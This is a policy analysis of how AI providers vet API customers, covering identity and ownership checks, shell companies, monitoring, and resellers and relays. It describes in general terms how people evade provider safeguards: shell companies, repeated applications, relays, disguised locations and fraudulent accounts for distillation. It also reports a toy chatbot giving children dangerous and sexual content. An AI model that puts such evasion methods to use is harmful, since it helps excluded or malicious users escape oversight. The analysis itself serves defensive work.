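| Anthropic identity verification | When prompted | When an organisation applies | Not listed | Not listed | Left to monitoring | Not listed |
| Gemini API terms | Age rule only | Not listed | Not listed | Business use only | Automated scanning | No products for minors |
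| Azure models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | For restricted models or weaker safeguards | Monitoring, with exceptions | Deployer's duty |
| Anthropic cyber programme | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Past work at higher levels, then monitoring | Mostly barred |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Some safeguards remain | Barred |
| OpenAI biology programmes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Customer reports misuse | Approved uses only |

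The owner column has the fewest entries. A bank opening a merchant account for a pharmacy must give Mastercard the names of the pharmacy's main owners, but an AI provider can approve a company for work on dangerous software flaws without publishing any requirement that the company name its owners. Providers may still learn the owners' names during risk screening.

### What the law requires

No general US law seems to require AI providers to verify their API customers. Sanctions law forbids dealings with certain people and companies, so providers have a reason to screen customers' names, but it does not require them to check passports.

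In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies that resembled Egan and Heim's scheme. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Because the rule applied to renting computers, it would not have covered a business that only sent requests to a finished model. The department had not issued a final version when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

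A narrower rule on chips took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An operator can't tell whether it needs a licence without knowing which customers are Chinese, so the rule indirectly requires operators to identify their customers.

Huxiu, a Chinese technology site, reported in *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026) that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on security grounds, and that Anthropic disabled both models for customers worldwide. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Mythos that month and then suspended it after the government raised security concerns.

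The shutdown was temporary. By August 21, Mythos 5 was available in Anthropic's security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and Fable 5 was back in service.

With the checks providers have now, it is nearly impossible to follow an order about nationality without also cutting off people it doesn't cover. A company that has passed every check has shown the passport of only one employee. Its other staff and its end users could be of any nationality. If governments want to issue such orders without shutting out everyone else, someone will have to collect far more identity documents than any provider does now.

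### When a seal is a bad sign

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, found that websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals, were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety tests by the company SiteAdvisor. Its software downloaded programs from websites and signed up for their mailing lists with new email addresses to find out which sites distributed unwanted software or sent spam. Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were fine, but about 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so seeing the seal gave a visitor more reason to worry.

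These sites were worse because of a selection effect, not because TRUSTe made them worse. A seal is most useful to a site that people would otherwise distrust, so dubious sites are especially keen to apply. If the certifier approves nearly all applicants, a disproportionate share of the sites it certifies will be dubious.

Suppose there are 900 honest businesses and 100 dishonest ones. A fifth of the honest ones (180) and 60 of the dishonest ones apply for a seal.

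Whether a seal is a good sign depends on how many dishonest applicants the certifier rejects. If it approves every applicant, 60 of the 240 sealed businesses (25%) are dishonest, compared with 40 of the 760 without a seal (about 5%). If it catches nine in ten of the dishonest applicants, only 6 of the 186 sealed businesses (3%) are dishonest, and the share among the rest rises to about 12%.

The seal is a good sign only if dishonest businesses are less likely than honest ones to earn it. A group's chance of earning it is the share that applies multiplied by the share of applicants that pass. In the example, dishonest businesses are three times as likely to apply, so they must be less than a third as likely to pass. Even a check that stopped half of the dishonest applicants would produce a seal that customers should distrust.

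Stricter checks may avoid the problem. In Edelman's data, sites certified under a more selective competing programme, run by the Better Business Bureau, did not show the same pattern.

The selection effect should be much weaker for OpenAI's organisation verification than for the TRUSTe seal. The seal was optional, and many good websites never applied for it. Verification is the only way to get access to certain models, so many honest developers have to go through it too. Meta's experience in Taiwan is mildly encouraging, since the advertisers who passed its compulsory identity check behaved better than the rest.

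The cybersecurity programmes are more exposed. Anthropic tells ordinary developers that they can review code and repair known flaws without joining, so the people with a strong reason to apply are professional testers and attackers. If the check is weak, the approved customers, who face fewer refusals, could easily include a higher share of criminals than the general public does. The demanding evidence required for Red Team Access therefore looks well judged. More trouble seems likely with Defense Access, which has a two-day target and is open to individuals.

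Anthropic also allows a refused applicant to reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. An applicant could therefore apply twenty times in less than five months, though reviewers would presumably become suspicious of repeated attempts.

OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and also depend on other safeguards.

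### Businesses whose papers are in order

A check can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Done, an American company, sold online treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by subscription. In November 2025, a federal jury convicted its founder and its clinical president of illegally distributing Adderall, a stimulant that can be abused. Prosecutors said Done had limited the information clinicians received about patients and had pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people who didn't qualify for them.

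Cerebral, a larger telehealth company, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $3.6 million to end a federal investigation into whether its business practices had encouraged improper prescriptions of the same kinds of drug.

These companies could have truthfully told a certifier that they used licensed clinicians and that each sale had a prescription. The problem was the instructions, targets and time limits that shaped what the clinicians did. A certifier could discover these pressures only by reading internal messages or comparing thousands of prescriptions.

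FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, is a similar case in AI. It sold Kumma, a talking teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told them where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual fetishes at length. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy withdrew its toys from sale.

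FoloToy was selling the toys again before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review, testing and improvements to its safety features. The technology site Futurism reported that its toys were soon running on newer OpenAI models. OpenAI does not appear to have announced what FoloToy had to prove to regain access. A week is quick compared with a three-year pharmacy accreditation, and a published standard for readmission would have made it easier to judge whether a week was enough.

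FoloToy could have passed any identity check, because it was a real company that wanted to put a chatbot in a toy and did so. A test of the product before launch might have caught the problem, but OpenAI had stopped requiring a review of applications two years earlier. The old review also relied on a form, whereas a reviewer would have had to talk to the bear at length to find the problem, since it occurred mainly in long conversations.

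### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can catch conduct that no application form would reveal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Anthropic had cut off several users in 2026 after noticing activity that looked like work on biological weapons. The users had evaded Anthropic's geographical restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic does not know whether they meant to build a weapon.

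An entry check had already failed here, because these users gained access from places where Anthropic does not offer its models. They were detected through their requests. The case does not show how many others disguised themselves better, and nobody outside the providers could estimate that number.

Monitoring usually works in stages. Google's *Abuse monitoring* explains the process for the Gemini API:

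1. Software scans requests and answers for dangerous or abusive content.
2. If a project keeps looking suspicious, authorised employees may read the flagged material.
3. Google may email the customer to ask what they are doing, limit their use or suspend them temporarily.
4. For serious violations, Google may close the account permanently, and the customer can appeal.

Providers also build some limits into the service, so that they don't have to rely on the customer's promises. In Anthropic's cyber programme, a customer with Defense Access through the API can use only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it can't use keys at all. If a customer exceeds its limit on approved people at the higher levels, the whole organisation loses its special access until it is back within the limit. These rules help with a problem that vetting can't solve, which is that a thief who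 steals an honest customer's key gets the access that customer was approved for.

### What monitoring misses

The most important gap is that some customers are exempt from some checks. On Google's cloud service, employees may read flagged requests only from customers who accepted Google's standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement, who are typically larger, are exempt by default. Google states this for most of its own models and for a new one with looser cybersecurity safeguards. Microsoft's exemptions from abuse monitoring likewise go to customers it already knows well.

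This approach substitutes vetting customers before they get access for monitoring what they do afterward. That is understandable, because a hospital doesn't want strangers reading its patients' records. But it works only if being a large, well-documented customer predicts good conduct, and a large customer also has more employees who might misbehave and more end users who could go unnoticed.

Anthropic mostly does the opposite. A customer who joins its cyber programme gets weaker safeguards and in return must accept more monitoring, including the storage of its requests. This seems the better principle, since a provider should most closely watch the customers who can do the most damage. However, an organisation with an existing exemption from data storage can use the programme internally without having its requests stored.

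Google applies a similar principle to other companies' strongest models. On its cloud service, it records all requests to recent models such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra and keeps them for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer use software to look for abuse. Customers are exempt only if the developer approves. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers must also share the data with Anthropic, which is stricter than the current arrangement on Amazon Bedrock.

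Checks are also limited by how long providers keep records. Google keeps Gemini API requests for 55 days and, on its cloud service, flagged ones for up to 90. Suppose the letting agent in the earlier example writes to tenants on April 1 and asks them to pay rent into his own account. If the software doesn't flag the letter in April and no tenant discovers the fraud until July, Google will have deleted the letter by the end of May. Longer storage would help investigators but reduce every honest customer's privacy.

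Finally, monitoring software analyzes only the text of a conversation, but the harm often depends on facts outside it, as with the letting agent's letters. The software also can't verify that a penetration tester has the client's permission. Anthropic requires in-house Red Team applicants to confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance, but nothing in a later request proves that this happened.

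An outsider can sometimes check such facts much more easily. PIRG's researchers did it by spending time testing a toy, and McCoy and his colleagues found out which banks served rogue pharmacies by making purchases with a credit card. Providers could hire people to buy and test the products that run on their models, starting with those for children or patients.

A certifier that promises repeated checks also has to carry them out. TRUSTe promised to re-examine each certified company every year, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case. The companies kept their seals throughout, and visitors could not tell which ones had been checked recently.

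## Can identity checks see through shell companies?

A passport and a register entry don't show who owns a shell company, and the firms that set up these companies often don't ask. In one experiment, researchers asked thousands of such firms to set up companies for strangers, and 22% of those that replied required no identity documents. AI providers have an advantage over these firms because they can look for links between accounts, and a customer who applies through many companies leaves more links to find.

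### What an ownership check involves

Suppose a company called Larkfield Analytics applies for API access. The official register confirms that it exists and that its only director is a Ms Hall, whose passport is genuine. But Ms Hall is a nominee, a professional stand-in who may hold the same post at hundreds of companies without knowing what they do. A company in another country owns Larkfield's shares, and a Mr Reed owns most of that company. The documents the provider has seen are all genuine, but none of them mentions Mr Reed.

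To find him, the provider would have to work upwards:

1. Get a list of Larkfield's shareholders from a register or from Larkfield itself.
2. If a shareholder is another company, get a list of its shareholders too, and continue until the names are all people.
3. Work out how much of Larkfield each person owns. If Mr Reed has 60% of the foreign company and it has 50% of Larkfield, his share is 60% of 50%, or 30%.
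4. Ask who controls Larkfield by other means, such as a right to appoint its directors or an agreement about how other shareholders vote.
5. Verify the identity of the people who emerge, and look for evidence that they really are the owners.

Most rules require a company to name only its larger owners. The usual threshold is 25%, which US law combines with a test of "substantial control". The control test is necessary because percentages alone can miss the people who run a company. If the foreign company held 40% of Larkfield instead of 50%, Mr Reed's share would be 24%, just under the threshold, but he might still make every decision. Five equal partners would each have 20%, so a check based only on percentages would name no one.

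The last step is the hardest because a register can show that Ms Hall holds a share, but not that she has privately agreed to do whatever Mr Reed tells her.

### Asking for a company without showing ID

Corporate service providers are firms that set up companies for clients. Under international rules, they should find out who the client is. In 2010 and 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they did by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, as described in *Global Shell Games*. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and asked what identity documents they would need.

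The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government purchasing. In a third, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidance treated as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality.

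The rules required firms to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID, but firms did so in only about a quarter of the replies. In another quarter or so they accepted weaker proof, in slightly more than a quarter they turned the customer down, and in 22% they asked for no identification. One firm had answered an earlier enquiry about confidentiality by saying that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

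The table gives the results for the main international sample, as a share of all emails sent:

| | Baseline (1,118 emails) | Corruption risk (429) | Terrorism risk (425) | Extra payment (381) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company without ID | 9% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| Asked for weaker ID | 16% | 14% | 11% | 18% |
| Asked for certified ID | 19% | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| Refused | 11% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
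| Did not reply | 45% | 54% | 58% | 50% |

Findley and his co-authors stress that, as a share of all emails, firms asked the corruption-risk customer for certified ID less often than the baseline customer. Most of that difference comes from firms that didn't reply. Among those that did, 33% asked the corruption-risk customer for certified ID, compared with 34% for the baseline customer. Warning signs made firms more likely to ignore the email but barely changed what firms asked for when they replied.

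Firms can also screen out a suspicious customer by not replying, so some of the silence may have been deliberate. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up question to the firms that had never replied, 91% of the international ones ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. However, the researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so the rise in silence from 45% to 58% for the terrorism-risk customer was probably a reaction to the customer.

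American firms did especially badly. The researchers tested 1,722 of them separately and received only ten replies that asked for certified ID. Firms in tax havens did much better than their reputation suggests. A customer would have to approach about 25 of them, on average, to get one offer that didn't require ID, compared with about 8 firms in rich countries.

Telling firms about the international rules made no clear difference. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, in emails to American firms reduced the share that drew an offer without ID from 11% to 8%. Like the Bank of Boston's fine, this suggests that firms respond more to an enforcer they fear than to a rule.

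*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that, ten years later, offers without ID had risen slightly, from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, while requests for certified ID had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so these changes may not be real, but there is little sign of improvement.

Several governments have created public registers of beneficial owners that an AI provider could consult, but the registers recorded what companies declared without asking for proof. Britain's register included a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ, whose residence was given as Heaven. Britain began phasing in identity checks for directors and declared owners in November 2025. These checks should remove obviously fake names, but they won't expose a real person who falsely claims to be the owner.

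### Asking banks for an account

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, and banks face stricter supervision than the firms that set up companies. For their next experiment, the same three researchers registered real companies in places including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Bangladesh. Research assistants then emailed about 5,000 banks, up to three times each, to ask about opening an account. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, or 22.7%.

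Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, and 116 scholars the researchers surveyed expected them to. In practice, the customer's risk made little difference. Banks were more likely to refuse or ignore a customer who insisted on secrecy, or one with links to Pakistan, which the researchers chose to signal a risk of terrorist financing. But they didn't ask these customers for more proof. They seemed to simply accept or reject each customer, then ask everyone they accepted for much the same documents.

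Greed doesn't seem to explain this, since a company with a turnover of $30 million got the same treatment as one with $500,000. The researchers think the staff were following standard procedures, which leave little room for judging individual customers. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about risk.

A more worrying result for AI providers is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say the documents had to be the owner's. The person writing to the bank was a research assistant who represented the company but didn't own it, so a bank that accepted the assistant's passport would have verified the wrong person. An AI provider that checks the ID of whoever fills in the application can make the same mistake.

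Because these were email exchanges rather than completed applications, some banks might have asked for the owner's passport later. The results are still a warning about a popular proposal. Under Google DeepMind's outline of an access review, AI providers would ask riskier companies for a full list of owners, which is roughly how banks were already supposed to work. If a provider can't reliably tell which companies are riskier, it would do better to ask every applicant for a sensitive model the same ownership questions.

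### What the United States stopped collecting

The US government had planned to collect owners' names itself. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and immediately faced lawsuits.

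In March 2025, the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies. FinCEN (2025) then narrowed the rule to companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States. The narrower rule covered about 20,000 companies, fewer than one in a thousand of the original number, and did not require them to name their American owners.

FinCEN made the change permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already filed. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says that the old rule burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that the change does not compromise national security.

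The loss to AI providers is mostly indirect, because the database was never public. The law gave access to investigators, and to banks with the customer's consent, and ordinary companies couldn't use it to check a customer. But an American owner who lies to an AI provider no longer has to repeat the lie to the government, where it could be a crime.

A provider that wants to know who owns an American company still has several sources:

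- State registers confirm that the company exists and usually name someone who accepts legal papers for it, but many don't list the owners.
- The company can supply its share records, an ownership chart and a signed statement. If the statement turns out to be false, the provider has a clear reason to close the account.
- Some foreign registers name the owners of a parent company abroad.
- Commercial databases combine public records and are most useful for large groups.

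Banks must still collect ownership information when a company opens an account. If a customer pays from an account in its own name, its bank should have asked who owns the company. But the bank won't normally share the answer, and the email experiment gives little reason to assume that the bank asked adequately. FinCEN also has to revise this requirement to make it consistent with the narrower reporting rule.

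States can set their own rules. Since January 2026, New York has required foreign limited liability companies registered there to disclose their owners, according to the law firm Troutman (2026), but this covers only a small part of the gap.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic has long refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China. In September 2025, it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are controlled from those countries through ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic therefore won't serve a Singapore company owned by a Chinese one, even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

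Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever its subsidiary operates. A subsidiary could also use Claude's answers to help its parent develop competing models.

The rule is part of the contract, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to follow its policy on supported regions. Anthropic can therefore close the account of a customer that breaks the rule, but first it has to find out who owns the customer. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic does this.

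Subsidiaries of big listed companies are fairly easy to check. Alibaba, for example, publishes annual reports, and its main subsidiaries are publicly known. An ordinary bank-style check would also catch most simple cases, because a majority owner is well above the 25% threshold.

Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20% of a customer. Their combined 60% stake appears to break the rule, but a form that lists only owners above 25% would omit all three.

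A chain of companies can also hide who controls a customer. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company and the holding company owns 60% of the customer, multiplying the shares gives 36%, less than half, but the Chinese company still controls the customer through the holding company. Anthropic's wording about control should cover this case, as long as somebody traces both steps.

### Open subsidiaries, hidden owners and stand-ins

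Shell companies and foreign subsidiaries are different problems. An open subsidiary does business under a known parent, so there is no hidden owner to uncover. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon includes all three parents on a list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

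The sales were legal, and OpenAI and Google knew who these customers were when they served them, so a better identity check would have made no difference. Only a different rule, such as Anthropic's, would have prevented the sales.

But Anthropic's rule hasn't kept everyone out. Ten months after the announcement, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group, a financial technology company, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists Microsoft's Azure as one of those services and also mentions software that disguises a user's location. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

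*Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) attributes the claim about Ant to unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. If the reports are right, the lesson for AI providers depends on whether the overseas entities hid their ownership when they applied. If an entity openly belonged to ByteDance, somebody failed to check who owned it or didn't think that was their job. That is quite possible when the customer buys through a cloud company, because the cloud company holds the customer's details but Anthropic wrote the rule. If the entity concealed its parent, looking up its ownership would not have been enough.

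When a shell company hides its owner, the provider has to do the full check, tracing ownership through each layer until it reaches a person. This is slow but can work, particularly if the provider refuses customers who won't explain their ownership structure. Rogue pharmacies have used shell companies to open merchant accounts, and banks have the same trouble identifying the owners.

A stand-in is harder to detect than either. If one of the recruits Uren describes also registers a company in her own name, she is its legal owner, and even a perfect search of every register will confirm it. Her only false claim is that she is acting for herself. The provider can discover this only from how the account is paid for and used, such as who pays the bills, where the requests come from, and whether they relate to the business she described.

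### Twenty applications

A check that cannot identify the owner has to judge each company separately, so the owner of 20 shell companies gets 20 tries, like the persistent applicant in the earlier example. If the provider refuses nine bad applications in ten and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

With 5 companies the chance is 41%, and with 10 it is 65%. On average, the owner gets in on the tenth try.

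A stricter check helps somewhat. If the provider refused 95% of bad applications instead of 90%, each one would be half as likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds would fall only from 88% to 64%.

The 88% figure rests on a strong assumption, that the outcome of each application is independent of the others, and it could be too high or too low. If one applicant in ten has convincing papers and always passes, while the other nine never do, the provider would still refuse 90% of first applications, but applying 20 times would be no better than applying once. If an applicant learns from each refusal, the chance of passing rises with each attempt, and 88% would be too low.

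### Linking the applications

The provider can also break the independence deliberately, by recognising that several applications come from the same person. Suppose it refuses the owner's first application and then recognises each later one with probability *q*. It automatically refuses those it recognises and gives the others the ordinary check. Each later application then succeeds with probability 0.1 × (1 − *q*), and the chance that at least one of the 20 gets through is

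1 − 0.9 × [1 − 0.1 × (1 − *q*)]¹⁹.

| Later applications the provider recognises | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 95% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

Recognising half of an owner's later applications helps almost as much as halving the success rate of every application, and recognising all of them limits the owner to one try.

Links are even more useful after the provider has admitted a customer. Suppose the owner gets five accounts, and the provider has a 50% chance of catching misconduct on each one within a month. If the provider treats the accounts separately, the chance that at least one survives is 97%. If it has linked them and closes all five when it catches any of them, that chance falls to 3%. Linking therefore makes each extra account increase the owner's risk of losing all access, when it would otherwise reduce that risk.

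A provider could link applicants by their owner, their source of payment or the way they use the model. Shell companies hide their owner's name, so matching names won't work if each of the 20 lists a different nominee. Under OpenAI's limit of one organisation per person, the owner would at least have to find 20 people.

Payment details often reveal more. Twenty companies that pay with the same card are easy to connect, and separate bank accounts for all of them take time and money to arrange. Patterns of use are even harder to disguise. Accounts that run the same unusual software, send nearly identical requests and become active at the same times probably have the same person behind them, even if the registers list different owners. However, these patterns appear only after service begins, and the AI provider may never see them if the customer buys access through a cloud marketplace such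 as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic evidently connected some accounts this way, since it attributed more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to a single operation.

Some links between companies are innocent. For example, many honest small companies share an address because the firm that set them up lets clients use its own. NABP counts two businesses as affiliates if they share a street address. That rule may work for a few hundred pharmacies, but an AI provider with a very large number of customers should treat a shared address as a reason to look more closely, not to refuse.

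Linking also raises the cost of getting in. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, an owner who needs an average of ten tries to get in spends about $10,000. If the provider recognises 80% of the owner's later applications, the average rises to 46 tries and $46,000. That would ruin the business of someone like the letting agent who wants to steal his tenants' rent, but it would be a trivial expense for a company the size of ByteDance.

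## Do resellers undo the checks?

Unauthorised resellers have largely undone the checks that are meant to keep people in China off American AI models. They advertise openly and often charge far less than the official price, and the AI provider sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's. But the provider can usually still read the requests, and the model refuses resellers' customers the same things it refuses anyone else. Authorised resellers are less of a problem if they check their own customers, and whether they do depends on how hard the provider presses them.

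### Resellers with permission

Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock are authorised resellers. The cloud company decides which documents to ask for, and the AI provider might not see the customer's name or requests. A customer refused by Anthropic can try a cloud company instead, so the checks on a model are only as strict as those of its least careful authorised seller.

A model router, such as OpenRouter, offers models from many AI providers through a single API. Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that legitimate routers have open agreements with the providers and charge standard rates. If a developer gives the router their own provider key, the provider has already checked that developer and can link the requests to them. If the router uses its own account, the provider has checked only the router and can't tell whether a hundred suspicious requests came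 from one person or from a hundred.

A router could solve much of this problem by assigning each customer a fixed code and attaching it to all of their requests. The provider could then see that the hundred requests came from one customer and ask the router to close that account, without learning the customer's name.

### Products that pass requests through

A deployer can become a reseller by accident if users can get its product to answer any prompt. Matt Lenhard, a software engineer who used to work on a router-like service, writes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026) that abusers opened accounts there in bulk to collect free credit, then started using the company's support chatbot as a free model. He adds that unauthorised resellers also sell access taken from consumer apps that run on the big providers' models.

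Suppose a shoe shop runs a poorly restricted chatbot, and strangers use it to write software. The provider may have checked the shop perfectly, but nobody has checked the strangers. The provider can read their requests, and if it knows what the account is for, it could easily see that they have nothing to do with shoes. This is a good reason to ask applicants how they plan to use the model. A dishonest applicant can lie, but an honest answer gives the provider something to compare the traffic with.

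### Relays

A relay pools accounts that it has opened or bought under other names, and gives each of its customers a key to the relay. In China, customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign credit card or an account with the AI provider.

| Route | Who has checked the customer | What the AI provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | Often nothing, unless the model has special terms |
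| Router, customer's own key | The AI provider | Requests under the customer's name |
| Router, router's account | The router | Requests under the router's name |
| Deployer's product | The deployer, if anyone | Requests under the deployer's name |
| Relay | Usually nobody | Requests under a false or borrowed name |

Relays are useful to others besides the people whom providers exclude by country. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, notes that hackers may use relays to write malicious commands or deceptive emails. Qian makes a similar point about terrorists, who could hide behind a relay just as a student in Shanghai could.

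### How big the relay market is

The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Haidian, a university and technology district of Beijing, sell access to American models. The figure comes from one occupant. A Lawfare article by Dagher, Xiao and Feldman appears to describe the same building and links to The Information's report, so both accounts probably rest on that one person.

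In this trade, merchants sell accounts and payment cards, other businesses combine the accounts into pools, and relays sell access to the pools under their own brands. According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole chain. If an AI provider shuts down one relay, the relay's suppliers and customers remain, and somebody else can connect them within hours.

The best count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. Markovic (2026) reports on the cybersecurity news site Help Net Security that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that its total later rose to more than 80,000. The company had kept looking for relays, so the increase doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold.

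Neither figure is a count of businesses, because one seller can run many servers and a group of friends can run one to share an account. In one cluster that Team Cymru examined, about 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or roughly 13 addresses per relay. That suggests many relays have few users, although a whole office can share a single address.

The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single company could remove most of them. But 87% of the first 10,867 relays ran the same free program, which probably makes them easier to recognise.

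Estimates of the money involved are much weaker. A blogger called gogoduck912 puts OpenRouter's annual revenue at $50 million and, using that as a benchmark, guesses that the relay market might be worth ten times as much.

### Copying Claude through relays

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed description of what large customers do with relays. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total is over 16 million, or about 700 exchanges per account.

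Anthropic says the companies bought access from commercial relay networks, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud providers, and replaced each account Anthropic closed. They also mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A single request rarely looked suspicious. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full, which thousands of honest customers might write. The traffic stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. Distillation isn't always illicit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers distil their own models and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it.

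The relays hid these customers only partly. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and were active at the same times, and traced them to particular researchers. It connected other accounts to senior Moonshot staff by comparing technical details of the requests with the staff's public profiles. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

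Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports the export controls its report defends. Outsiders can't check the attributions, because Anthropic holds the records. But it said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

This evidence suggests that relays are least effective at hiding their largest customers. Somebody who sends 13 million requests leaves a pattern even when the requests are spread across thousands of accounts, while a fraudster who needs twenty letters or a would-be poisoner who needs a few answers leaves almost none. To stop these smaller customers, the provider has to rely on what it can learn from each request and on the model's refusals.

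Before it published the February report, Anthropic had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often. In April it began checking some customers' identity documents. Yet the operation it linked to Alibaba ran from April 22 to June 5 and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges, according to the newsletter globeinteldesk. That is about 1.7 times as many as the three earlier campaigns combined. The new checks didn't stop such operations, but the increase doesn't prove that they became more common, because Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

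### What the discounts show

Most relays advertise a discount on the official price. If the checks made access scarce, relays would probably charge more than that price, as ticket touts do for a sold-out concert. Qian reports that relays usually charge 1 yuan for $1 worth of tokens, the fragments of text that AI providers bill by. Lenhard tracked 49 relays and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest and 94.1% at the tenth cheapest.

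One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or less than 2 cents per dollar of credit. Lenhard's article misstates this as $0.13 of usage for every dollar spent, which would make the relay nearly eight times as expensive as Anthropic. The correct figure is 0.13 yuan for every dollar of usage.

Relays pay little or nothing for much of what they sell, whereas a tout has to buy the ticket, so these prices are not good evidence that the checks are worthless. Qian lists several sources of supply, including free credit for new accounts, educational discounts, unused quotas and accounts bought with stolen cards, but could not establish how much of the supply depends on stolen cards. Some relays also divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, since a subscriber can use far more than $200 would buy through the API.

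*Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes another source of access, brokers who buy unused credits from start-ups and resell them. One pitch offered access at 40% to 50% below the list price, and one broker claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. The people who use these credits have not been checked, even if the start-up that sold the credits is a real company that passed every check honestly.

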